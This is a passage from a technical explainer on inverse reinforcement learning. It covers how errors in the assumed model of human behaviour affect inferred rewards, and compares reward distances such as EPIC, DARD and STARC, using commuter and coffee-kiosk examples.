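# Error bounds on inferred rewards when the model of human behaviour is wrong

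## Inferring what a person wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that tries to work out what a person wants from what they do. Stuart Russell raised the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng formalised it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This works well for chess, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, but less well for cleaning a table, because nobody has a formula for a clean table. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from recorded behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it.

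Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Inferring a reward is harder than recording behaviour, but it lets researchers predict what people would do in conditions the data don't cover. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so past data could not show how Danes would respond to a low one. In 2022, Gillingham and colleagues estimated what car owners wanted under the high tax and used those estimates to compute what they would do under other taxes. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16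 to 24%.

Inferring what a person wants from what they do depends on an assumption about how wants produce behaviour, and that assumption is always partly false. We need both proof and measurement to determine how far a false assumption can push the inferred reward from the true one, and both require some terms to be defined.

### A commute as a decision process

A commuter travels to the same office every morning. A *state* is a situation she can be in: at home, on the direct train, at the junction where she changes trains on the faster route, or at the office, having arrived early, on time or late. An *action* is something she can do in a state. At home, she can take the direct train or the junction route. At the junction, she can hurry to the next platform or dawdle. On the direct train, she can read or doze, and it makes no difference which she does.

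*Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after each action. If she hurries, she arrives early 85% of the time and late the other 15%. If she dawdles, she arrives early 10% of the time. The direct train always arrives on time.

Her *reward function* gives a value to each step from one state to the next. Let it be 10 for the step that ends in an early arrival, 8 for arriving on time, and 0 for arriving late and for every other step. A *discount rate* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less (a higher γ means more patience). The total for one morning, which the field calls the return, is

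R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

where s₀ is the first state, a₀ the first action, and so on. With γ = 0.9, an arrival on the second step counts for nine-tenths of its face value. Researchers call the whole arrangement a Markov decision process; "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action.

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and it represents observed behaviour. Its expected return is the average return over all the ways the morning could go. Taking the junction route and always hurrying earns 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65, the direct train earns 7.2, and taking the junction route and dawdling earns 0.9. The *policy ordering* ranks all policies by expected return, including those that choose between actions at random. For most purposes the ordering matters more than the returns themselves, since doubling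 every reward would double every return without changing the ranking.

### Three models of behaviour

A *behavioural model* turns a reward function into a policy. Three of them cover most of the literature, and all three start from the value of an action. Write Q∗(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and choosing perfectly from then on:

Q∗(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q∗(s′, a′) ],

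where E averages over the possible next states s′ and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there.

Under the optimality model, which Ng and Russell used, a person takes only actions with the highest Q∗. The commuter would take the junction route every day and hurry every time. When two actions tie, the model does not determine how often she takes each. For this reason, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, record only which actions an optimal policy takes, not how often it takes them. The model's weakness is that a single morning of dawdling contradicts it.

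The *Boltzmann-rational model*, for which researchers usually cite work that Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007, allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q∗(s, a)).

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and the probabilities in each state must add up to one. The noise parameter β measures how consistently the person picks the better action. At β = 1, the commuter's two routes, worth 7.65 and 7.2, give her a 61% chance of going through the junction. A much larger β would bring that chance close to 100%, and a β near zero would bring it close to 50%.

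Maximal causal entropy, which Brian Ziebart introduced, puts the randomness inside the goal. The person maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ],

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices, and α sets how much that evenness counts. The resulting policy looks much like the Boltzmann one, π(a | s) ∝ exp(Qˢ(s, a)/α), except that a "soft" value takes the place of Q∗:

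Qˢ(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ α log Σ exp(Qˢ(s′, a′)/α) ],

with the sum over the next actions a′. The change looks small, but it alters the prediction. A Boltzmann-rational commuter slips up today but values the junction as though she would never slip up later. The entropy model gives credit to situations in which acting at random costs nothing, such as the direct train, where reading and dozing come to the same. With α = 1 it puts the chance of the junction route at 46%, so the preferred route flips. Skalse and Abate use a similar pair of train journeys to defend the model as a picture of limited rationality: someone who knows they make mistakes may well avoid a route that punishes them.

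The formula is more settled than the meaning of its randomness. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the randomness as a way to model suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Economists derive the same choice probabilities from a different assumption. In Rawat and Rust's account, the person chooses perfectly but based on factors the observer cannot see, so a choice that looks random to the observer has a reason. The two interpretations are hard to distinguish from data, but the commuter who dawdled made a mistake only under the first.

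### Running the model backwards

Inference works backwards from choices to rewards. Suppose the learner is given the rewards for arriving early (10) and late (0) and must infer the reward for arriving on time. In its data, the commuter takes the junction route on 61% of mornings. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, a 61:39 split means that the junction route is worth 0.45 more than the direct train, which puts the on-time reward at 8. The learner gets the correct value because its model of the commuter is correct.

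The general setup, in Skalse and Abate's notation apart from a lower-case h, has four parts. R∗ is the person's true reward function and g is the true behavioural model, so the observed policy is g(R∗). The learner assumes a model f and settles on a reward function R_h that reproduces what it saw:

f(R_h) = g(R∗).

*Misspecification* means that f differs from g. The error is the distance between R_h and R∗. Choosing this distance takes some care, because two reward functions can differ greatly in their values and still rank all policies the same way. The assumed model f includes the shape of the noise, a value for β or α, a discount rate and a set of transition probabilities. A learner with the right formula is therefore still misspecified if it is wrong about how patient the commuter is or how often the connection fails.

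In the commute example, suppose the commuter is Boltzmann-rational but the learner assumes maximal causal entropy with α = 1. The learner can reproduce the same 61% exactly, but only by setting the on-time reward at about 7.3 instead of the true 8. How much this error matters depends on how the inferred reward is used. The best policy, taking the junction route and hurrying, is the same under both values, so an assistant that could carry it out would lose nothing. But the error can change how other policies are ranked. The true reward function puts the direct train ahead of a policy of taking the junction route and hurrying nine times in ten, by 7.2 to about 7.0, while the inferred one puts the direct train behind, at about 6.6.

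For some uses, such as imitating the commuter, a false account of her motives hardly matters as long as the imitation is good. Skalse and Abate instead consider the case where the aim is to find out what the person actually wants.

### Sampling noise and ambiguity

Two other things can put an inferred reward in the wrong place, and neither comes from a wrong model.

One source of error is too little data. The equation above assumes the learner knows the whole policy, but a real learner has only a finite record. After 100 mornings, the observed share of junction trips would typically be off by about five percentage points, which moves the inferred on-time reward by about 0.2. After 10,000 mornings, the error in the reward would be about 0.02. The error of 0.7 from assuming the wrong model does not shrink, however long the learner watches. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse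 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same split in a proof, writing the total error as the sum of a misspecification term and an estimation error, of which only the estimation error shrinks with more data.

The other is *ambiguity*, meaning that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour even when the model is exactly right and the data are unlimited. If the commuter is optimal and goes through the junction every day, arriving on time could be worth anything below 8.5 to her, and watching her for longer would not narrow that down. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, since every policy is optimal under it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this degeneracy and suggests picking the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. In the commute, that rule would set the on-time reward as low as the method permits, however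 much she values being on time. The rule is a way to break ties between rewards that fit her behaviour, and her behaviour gives no evidence for the one it picks.

Noisy behaviour carries more information, because the proportions in which a person chooses actions show how much better one action is than another. Some ambiguity still remains. A reward function that subtracts 0.9 when the commuter boards the direct train and gives 9 instead of 8 when it arrives produces the same return, and so the same behaviour, under all three models. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves for entropy-based models that a learner can recover the reward up to a constant if it observes behaviour under the same reward with two different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments. That condition is hard to meet with data on people, because researchers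 cannot set a person's discount rate.

Whether ambiguity does harm depends on where the learner uses the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate find it unproblematic for all three standard models if the learner uses the reward in the environment it came from, but there is no such guarantee for a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) start from the same difficulty in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, where all the rewards in the "feasible set" explain the old behaviour but may lead to different policies in the new setting. Gleave and Toyer add that rewards that match on everything in the record can still differ in states the person never visited. Misspecification is a separate problem because it can shift the whole set of candidate rewards so that it excludes the true one, which a better rule for choosing among the candidates cannot then recover.

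### Why the model is never exactly right

Skalse and Abate write that a complete account of how wants turn into actions would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. The three standard models are a line or two of algebra each, so they are unlikely to be exact, and data from people differ visibly from data that the models generate.

Some apparent errors in behaviour come from incomplete records. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of healthcare, where a clinician may act on something the records leave out. A sound decision then looks like a poor one, and the learner infers a strange motive to explain it. Limits on attention can have a similar effect. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) studies simulated driving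 among cones, parked cars and ice patches, and notes that standard methods assume the driver has a complete and accurate view of the task. For comparison, it gives the standard method an extra reward term for crossing ice. The method can then infer that a driver who failed to notice the ice likes driving on it.

Better models of human behaviour reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains apparently irrational choices through imperfect memory, but acknowledges that its memory model is probably too simple to describe real people. Learning the behavioural model from data instead of writing it by hand has a different limitation. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a learner that prefers simple explanations, and infers the reward and the model together from one stream of behaviour, always has degenerate solutions available. Roughly, the data determine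 the combination of wants and habits, but not how to separate the two.

In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse asks whether a small error in the model of human behaviour produces only a small error in the inferred reward. If it does, a roughly plausible model may be enough, but if it does not, he writes, "we should probably give up on" inverse reinforcement learning. That seems a little strong, since the answer could be yes for some errors and no for others.

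### One reward, one policy

The equation f(R_h) = g(R∗) also assumes that neither the reward R∗ nor the policy changes over time. The policy is stationary, so the commuter's probabilities at the junction are the same in March as in October. Gleave and Toyer give the mathematical reason for assuming a stationary policy. In a problem with no end date, the future looks the same from every point in time, so the policy has no reason to depend on the time. This argument requires the reward to stay the same.

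In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier research on modelling people treats their policy as fixed, and they study someone who is still learning. Their example is a film viewer who tries several genres before finding that thrillers suit her best. Her choices change as she finds out what she likes, but her reward function stays the same.

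## Measuring how far an inferred reward is from the true one

The obvious way to measure the error in an inferred reward is to subtract it from the true one. Suppose the commuter stops every morning at a station kiosk that sells coffee, tea and juice, worth 1, 0.8 and 0 to her. Her reward function R is then (1, 0.8, 0). The kiosk is a decision process with a single state, because she returns to the same counter the next day whatever she buys. The standard measure of the difference between two reward functions written this way is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

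By this measure R is about 127 away from 100R, which is (100, 80, 0), although the two rank every policy identically. But 0.001R and −0.001R are less than 0.003 apart, although coffee is the best choice under one and the worst under the other. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) make the general point that the distance can be arbitrarily large between two rewards with the same policy ordering and arbitrarily small between two with opposite orderings. The objection also applies to the squared parameter error that Hong, Bhatia and Dragan used in their 2022 study of misspecification.

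Checking the inferred reward against held-out data fails for a different reason. Suppose juice makes up 1% of the commuter's recorded purchases and the learner wrongly values it at 2. Its average error on the data is only 0.02, but an assistant that buys whatever scores highest will bring her juice every day. Optimising a reward moves behaviour away from the data, as Skalse and colleagues note, so accuracy on the data may not carry over to the new behaviour. In a 2025 ICML paper, Fluri and colleagues showed that a low enough error does guarantee low *regret*, meaning the true reward lost by following a policy chosen with the inferred reward. But they also proved that for any fixed level of error, however small, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret.

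A third option is to train a policy on the inferred reward and measure how much true reward it earns. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It takes a lot of computation, and a bad score may mean only that the training failed. A good score can also hide errors in the inferred reward. In their example, a user prefers A to B to C, but the agent learns the order A, C, B. The agent goes to A and gets a perfect score, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the outcome the user likes least. To detect this kind of error, a distance between rewards has to compare the whole ordering.

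### Three changes that leave the ordering alone

Some changes to a reward function make no difference to how it ranks policies, and a good distance should count them as zero.

*Potential shaping* moves reward between earlier and later steps. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and sets

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole path, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state and so is the same whatever the person does. The reward function that subtracted 0.9 for boarding the direct train and gave 9 instead of 8 on arrival came from potential shaping with Φ = −1 for the train and 0 everywhere else. At the kiosk, which has only one state, shaping adds the same constant to the reward for every drink.

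*Next-state redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the expected reward the same:

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)] for every s and a,

where S′ is the random next state. When the commuter hurries at the junction, she gets 10 for arriving early (85% of the time) and 0 for arriving late. A reward function that pays 8.5 for hurrying, however it turns out, comes to the same thing. Rewards for steps that can never happen, such as arriving late on the direct train, can take any value at all.

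*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

In 2023 Skalse and Abate proved that, for given transition probabilities and a given discount rate, two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of potential shaping, next-state redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. Any other change reverses, creates or removes a preference between some pair of policies.

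Sharing an optimal policy is a much weaker condition. The rewards (1, 0.8, 0) and (1, 0, 0.2) both make coffee the best choice, but they rank tea and juice in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate also characterise this looser equivalence. To change a reward while keeping the same actions optimal, you can give each state any new value, then set the rewards so that the optimal actions achieve exactly that value and all others achieve less.

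### EPIC and DARD

Gleave and colleagues' own distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), was the first to compare rewards directly without training a policy. It begins by removing potential shaping, replacing R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here A is a random action, and S and S′ are independent random states. If shaping raises the potential of s, the first term falls and −R(s, A, S′) rises by the same amount, so the changes cancel. Changes in the potential of s′ cancel in the same way, and the last term removes constants. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards over a broad sample of transitions, and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 when the correlation is perfect and 1 when it is perfectly negative.

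The formula contains no transition probabilities. This is deliberate, because it lets Gleave and colleagues bound regret even in environments that nobody has seen yet. If an agent follows the best policy for R_B when the true reward is R_A, it loses at most

16K ‖R_A‖ D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ),

where ‖R_A‖ is the Euclidean size of the true reward. K grows when the sample of transitions under-represents the ones that the optimal policies make. The bound can be very loose. With a uniform sample, K can be as high as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For the commute, with six states and two actions, that is 72, and with γ = 0.9 the multiplier in front of ‖R_A‖ and the distance comes to 11,520.

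Because EPIC ignores the transition probabilities, it also does not remove next-state redistribution. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that, starting from any reward function, redistribution alone can produce two others whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1. Each of the three standard behavioural models gives the same policy for both. A learner with a correct behavioural model could therefore pick the wrong reward function and get close to the worst possible EPIC score, even though its policy would be no worse.

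Skalse and colleagues also object to measuring regret against the size of the reward function. Someone who values the three drinks at 1,000.01, 1,000 and 1,000 can lose at most 0.01 a morning, so a bound proportional to those values is useless to her. They want to compare the loss with the gap between the best and worst policies.

Choosing S and S′ independently causes a more practical problem, because many of the resulting transitions are impossible. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. Such a step never appears in the training data, so the learned reward's value there is arbitrary. In one of their simulations, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. They trained a reward model on labelled examples, and a policy trained on that model earned 12.0 per episode,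 compared with 9.6 for one trained on the true reward. (The labels included shaping, which can make training easier.) The EPIC distance between the model and the true reward was nevertheless 0.69.

Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), keeps the correlation step but draws next states from a model of the environment:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

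where S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ one that can follow s′. DARD put the same model only 0.03 from the truth. In a second simulation, with a robot arm, EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. It placed the one whose policy earned 32.8 slightly closer to the truth than the one whose policy earned 82.3, and DARD reversed them.

DARD does not completely avoid impossible steps either. In its last term, S″ follows s′ rather than S′, so the step from S′ to S″ may be impossible. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states in a loop, where every action leads to the next state. DARD assigns a positive distance to two rewards that differ only on impossible steps and are zero on all others. Wulfe and colleagues don't prove a regret bound, and they warn that DARD is sensitive to noise where neighbouring steps all have nearly the same reward, as in robotics with short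 time steps.

### STARC, step by step

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances built directly on the ordering theorem. The version that Skalse and Abate use for their misspecification results has three steps.

The first step is to standardise R by replacing it with the reward function of smallest Euclidean size that potential shaping and next-state redistribution can make from it. There is always exactly one such function. In the kiosk example, shaping can only add the same constant to every reward, so the smallest version averages zero, and (1, 0.8, 0) becomes (0.4, 0.2, −0.6).

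Next, normalise by dividing by the size, here about 0.75. This removes positive scaling and leaves (0.53, 0.27, −0.80).

Finally, measure the Euclidean distance between the two results and halve it, so that it runs from 0 to 1:

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖,

where s(R) is R after the first two steps. The reward (10, 8, 0) standardises to the same three numbers as (1, 0.8, 0), so their distance is 0. For (0.8, 1, 0), which swaps coffee and tea, the standardised reward is (0.27, 0.53, −0.80) and the distance is 0.19. The negative, (−1, −0.8, 0), is at distance 1.

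Normalising turns every reward function into a vector of length 1, except one that makes all policies equally good, which becomes zero. Half the distance between two vectors of length 1 is sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between them, so a distance of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, and perpendicular rewards score 0.71. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal rewards, which does not match their definition. They also say that almost all reward functions are about 0.5 apart, but under the formula two random rewards in a large environment would usually be closer to 0.71 apart. The distance is exactly 0.5 between a reward that makes all policies equally good, such as (5, 5, 5), and any reward that does not. Several of their theorems use 0.5 as a threshold, and these still hold, but the mismatch changes how large an error the threshold represents.

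Finding the smallest version of a reward is hard in a big environment. Skalse and colleagues offer an easier way to standardise, which they call value-adjusted levelling:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as a random one. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution, and using V as a potential removes shaping. The calculation needs only samples from the environment and an estimate of V.

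### Upper and lower bounds on regret

The angle between two reward functions matters because a small angle means they rank policies in nearly the same way. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it makes each transition, with later transitions counted less according to the discount rate. The policy's expected return is the sum of these coordinates, each multiplied by the reward for its transition. A reward function is therefore a direction in this space, and policies further along that direction rank higher.

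Skalse and colleagues turn this into two properties. Write J₁ for expected return under the true reward and J₂ for expected return under the inferred one. Suppose someone replaces policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that the inferred reward ranks at least as high, so J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁). A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that the true loss is always limited by

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

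It is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some replacement of this kind loses at least

L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

Completeness also requires the distance between two rewards to be zero if, under each of them, all policies have the same value. Soundness puts an upper bound on worst-case regret, and completeness a lower bound. If both hold, a small distance guarantees that no such replacement can do much harm, and a large distance guarantees that at least one would do significant harm.

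The kiosk example shows how this differs from buying the wrong drink. The true reward is (1, 0.8, 0) throughout, and each loss is a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies.

| Inferred reward (coffee, tea, juice) | Angle | STARC distance | Loss from always buying the inferred favourite | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 8, 0) | 0° | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| (0.8, 1, 0) | 22° | 0.19 | 20% | 36% |
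| (1, 0, 0.2) | 60° | 0.50 | 0% | 84% |
| (3, 0, 2) | 90° | 0.71 | 0% | 93% |
| (−1, −0.8, 0) | 180° | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Under the inferred reward (0.8, 1, 0), an assistant that buys the inferred favourite brings tea, which lowers the commuter's true reward by 0.2. A different choice could lower it more. Always buying coffee scores 0.8 under the inferred reward, and so does buying tea four days in five and juice on the fifth, but switching from the first to the second cuts her true reward from 1 to 0.64. Except in the first row, the worst-case loss is between 1 and 1.9 times the distance. The loss from buying the inferred favourite follows no such pattern.

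Every STARC distance is both sound and complete. The proof of soundness compares the standardised rewards. If they are close, each policy earns nearly the same return under both, because the returns differ by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest difference in reward at any single step. If no policy's return differs by more than x, then switching policies in a way that raises the return under one reward can lower the return under the other by at most 2x. Converting back to the original scale gives the constant U. The guarantee can weaken as the person becomes more patient, because the factor 1/(1 − γ) rises from 10 at γ = 0.9 to 100 at γ = 0.99.

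Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two distances that are both sound and complete stay within constant multiples of each other. Another distance with the same guarantees could therefore have better constants, but it would be zero, or shrink towards zero, for the same errors. EPIC is neither sound nor complete, and the three-state loop shows that DARD is not complete either.

In experiments, STARC correlates with regret more strongly than EPIC and DARD do, but its advantage is smaller than the theory might suggest. Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and four actions, and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with value-adjusted levelling. Summing absolute differences instead of squared ones raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. They measured only the regret of optimal policies,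 which is not the quantity the theorems bound.

Distances estimated from samples are less accurate. An experiment on a simulated robot arm used a version of STARC without the division by 2, so distances could range from 0 to 2. The estimated distance from the true reward was about 0.90 for a shaped copy, which should have been at 0, and 1.71 for the negative, which should have been at 2. The estimates still ranked the test rewards correctly, but an estimated distance of 0.9 could mean no error.

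### Newer measures

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents EPIC, DARD and STARC as the distance metrics for evaluating learned rewards. Recent proposals are mostly meant to make comparison less computationally demanding or less dependent on good data. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) object that STARC needs value functions, and that estimating them can take about as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison was meant to avoid. They also point out that a real data set covers few transitions. In a ten-by-ten grid there are at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Their distance, SRRD, adds further averages to EPIC's first step so that missing transitions distort it less. In their experiments, SRRD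 was better than earlier distances at recognising that two rewards came from the same agent, which is useful but is a different task from bounding regret.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), drops distances between rewards and compares rankings. A person says which of two trajectories (recorded courses of behaviour) they prefer, for many pairs, and the coefficient measures how often the reward function agrees. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula as

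(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

where P counts agreements, Q counts disagreements, and X₀ and Y₀ count pairs that only the reward function or only the person treats as tied. The result runs from −1 to 1. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses it because training a policy in the environments it studies would be too expensive.

Counting agreements does not measure how much better one option is than another. The reward (1, 0.1, 0) ranks coffee, tea and juice correctly, so it scores a perfect 1 on single purchases. Its STARC distance from (1, 0.8, 0) is 0.37, because the two rewards give opposite rankings of tea for sure and a coin toss between coffee and juice. The coefficient's definition also covers chance mixtures of trajectories, so it can detect this difference, but only if someone includes that comparison.

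*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies the same idea of standardising first to language models. It standardises reward models so that those that rank policies the same way count as equal, then compares the whole distribution of rewards each one gives. The more usual comparison of average rewards misses differences among the highest-scoring outputs, which matter most once a policy is being optimised for high scores.

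### One environment and the worst case

A STARC distance applies to one set of transition probabilities and one discount rate. The rewritten reward, which gives the commuter 8.5 for hurrying, early or late, is at distance zero from the original while the connection fails 15% of the time. If the connection began to fail half the time, hurrying would really be worth 5, but the rewritten reward would still give 8.5. The distance would then be positive, even though neither reward function had changed.

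A distance between rewards that ignores the environment can't put a lower bound on regret in every environment. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same and regret is always zero. Skalse and colleagues don't regard dependence on the environment as a serious limitation, since anyone who plans to use a reward somewhere new can compute the distance with the new environment's transition probabilities. That works for a researcher testing a learned reward against a known one, but is less help to someone who doesn't yet know where the reward will be used. The proofs by Skalse and colleagues also assume a finite number of states and actions, although they can estimate the distance in continuous environments.

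Worst-case regret is also a strict standard. In the table, (1, 0, 0.2) is 0.5 from the true reward, but an assistant that always buys the favourite would bring coffee and lose nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a more lenient measure, the best-response distance, which adds up the true reward lost by taking the action that each successive estimate ranks highest. This distance is zero for (1, 0, 0.2). *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning (2025)* also includes a measure that is zero whenever two rewards have the same optimal policies. Skalse and Abate accept that STARC is demanding and that weaker guarantees might hold under another measure.

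The lenient measures seem reasonable if the assistant can find and carry out the best policy in the environment it learned from, but they give little protection against bad choices when it can't. For example, if the kiosk runs out of coffee, an assistant that inferred (1, 0, 0.2) will bring the commuter juice, although she likes tea almost as much as coffee.

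## Misjudging how noisily a person chooses, and the general test for a harmless error

Misjudging how noisily the commuter chooses leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and the learner assumes β = 2. Coffee, tea and juice at the kiosk are worth 1, 0.8 and 0 to her, so she buys them on about 46%, 37% and 17% of mornings. Because the learner overestimates her consistency, it explains this split with smaller differences in reward and infers (0.5, 0.4, 0). This is half the true reward, so every policy keeps its rank and the STARC distance is zero.

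The same thing happens in any environment, because multiplying every reward by c multiplies every Q∗ by c, and the Boltzmann formula depends only on the product βQ∗. The inferred reward is therefore the true one multiplied by the true β and divided by the assumed β. In the entropy model, where only the ratio of reward to α matters, assuming twice the true α doubles the inferred reward. Behaviour alone can't distinguish someone who cares a lot and chooses carelessly from someone who cares little and chooses carefully, but this doesn't affect the ranking of one person's policies.

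Misjudging β does matter when an assistant weighs one person's wants against another's. Suppose it must order the same drink for the commuter and a colleague. She prefers coffee to tea by 0.2, and he prefers tea to coffee by 0.15. Her β is 1 and his is 2, but the learner assumes 2 for both. It therefore infers his preference correctly but halves hers to 0.1, so the assistant orders tea even though coffee has the higher total reward.

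The halving also requires that the learner be free to shrink every reward. In the original commute, the learner was given the rewards for arriving early (10) and late (0) and had to infer only the on-time reward. If it assumes β = 2, the 61:39 split between the routes leads it to infer an on-time reward of 8.25 instead of 8. It then values the direct train at 7.43 and ranks it above taking the junction route and hurrying nineteen times in twenty, which is worth 7.31. This ranking is wrong, because the train is really worth only 7.2. The data do contain a sign of the error, since no on-time reward reproduces both her choice of route and her behaviour at the junction. With β = 1 she dawdles on about one visit to the junction in 1,800, while the learner's model predicts one in 3.3 million.

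### Four conditions

Skalse and Abate turn the idea of a harmless error into a definition. Given some distance between reward functions, the assumed model f is *ε-robust* to misspecification with the true model g if four conditions hold for all reward functions R₁ and R₂:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce.
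4. f and g are different.

For short, we say that f *tolerates* g. The main condition is the first, which requires any inferred reward R₁ that explains the behaviour to be within ε of the true reward R₂. Condition 3 rules out behaviour that the learner's model can't explain, like the commute with two fixed rewards, because the result then depends on the algorithm. Condition 4 only excludes the case where f and g are the same, since the model is then not misspecified.

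Condition 2 concerns a learner whose model is correct. It excludes cases where a learner with a wrong model gets close to the true reward only by luck. Suppose there are four possible reward functions, A, B, C and D, with A close to B, C close to D, and B far from C. The assumed model predicts the same policy for B and C, so a learner who saw that policy couldn't tell them apart. If the person's reward is A or B, she does what the model predicts for A, and if it is C or D, she does what the model predicts for D. The learner always ends up close to the truth, but only because she never follows the policy the model predicts for B and C.

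The definition covers the worst case, so a single bad pair of reward functions violates it, however unlikely that pair is. Someone with a good idea of what the person might want can apply the conditions to a smaller set of likely rewards. If the true reward lies in that set with 95% probability, and the learner picks from the set whenever it can, the guarantee holds with at least 95% probability. Condition 3 must then hold on the smaller set as well.

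### Turning behaviour into rewards

Checking every pair of reward functions would be hopeless, but Skalse and Abate prove a theorem that makes it unnecessary. It assumes that f never produces the same policy from two reward functions that are a positive distance apart:

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies d(R₁, R₂) = 0.

Under this assumption, f is ε-robust to misspecification with g exactly when f ≠ g and

g = f ∘ t, where d(R, t(R)) ≤ ε for every R.

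Here t is a transformation that turns each reward function into another, and f ∘ t means applying t first and then f. The person behaves exactly as the assumed model predicts for someone with a slightly different reward. If the learner assumes β = 2 when the true value is 1, t halves every reward. t could also represent a bias or a drift in what the person wants.

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose first that g = f ∘ t. The learner finds a reward R_h for which

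f(R_h) = g(R∗) = f(t(R∗)).

Since f produces the same policy from R_h and t(R∗), the assumption implies that the distance between them is zero. The true reward R∗ is within ε of t(R∗), so by the triangle inequality R_h is also within ε of R∗, which proves condition 1. Condition 2 follows from the assumption, and condition 3 holds because f produces each policy g(R) from the reward t(R).

Suppose instead that f is ε-robust to g. By condition 3, for every reward R there is some reward from which f produces the policy g(R). Let t(R) be one such reward. Then g = f ∘ t, and t(R) is within ε of R by condition 1.

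The map t is the learner's mistake: it takes each true reward to one that the learner could infer in its place. The theorem is useful because small changes to a reward are much easier to survey than possible behaviours. You can find everything f tolerates by listing the transformations that move no reward further than ε and applying f after each one.

Only the first half of the proof needs the assumption about f. Without it, f might produce the same policy for rewards up to ε apart while t moves them by another ε, and Skalse and Abate show that the guarantee weakens to 2ε. The Boltzmann-rational and entropy models satisfy the assumption under the STARC distance, because only potential shaping and next-state redistribution leave their policies unchanged. The optimality model does not satisfy it.

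### Keeping the whole ordering

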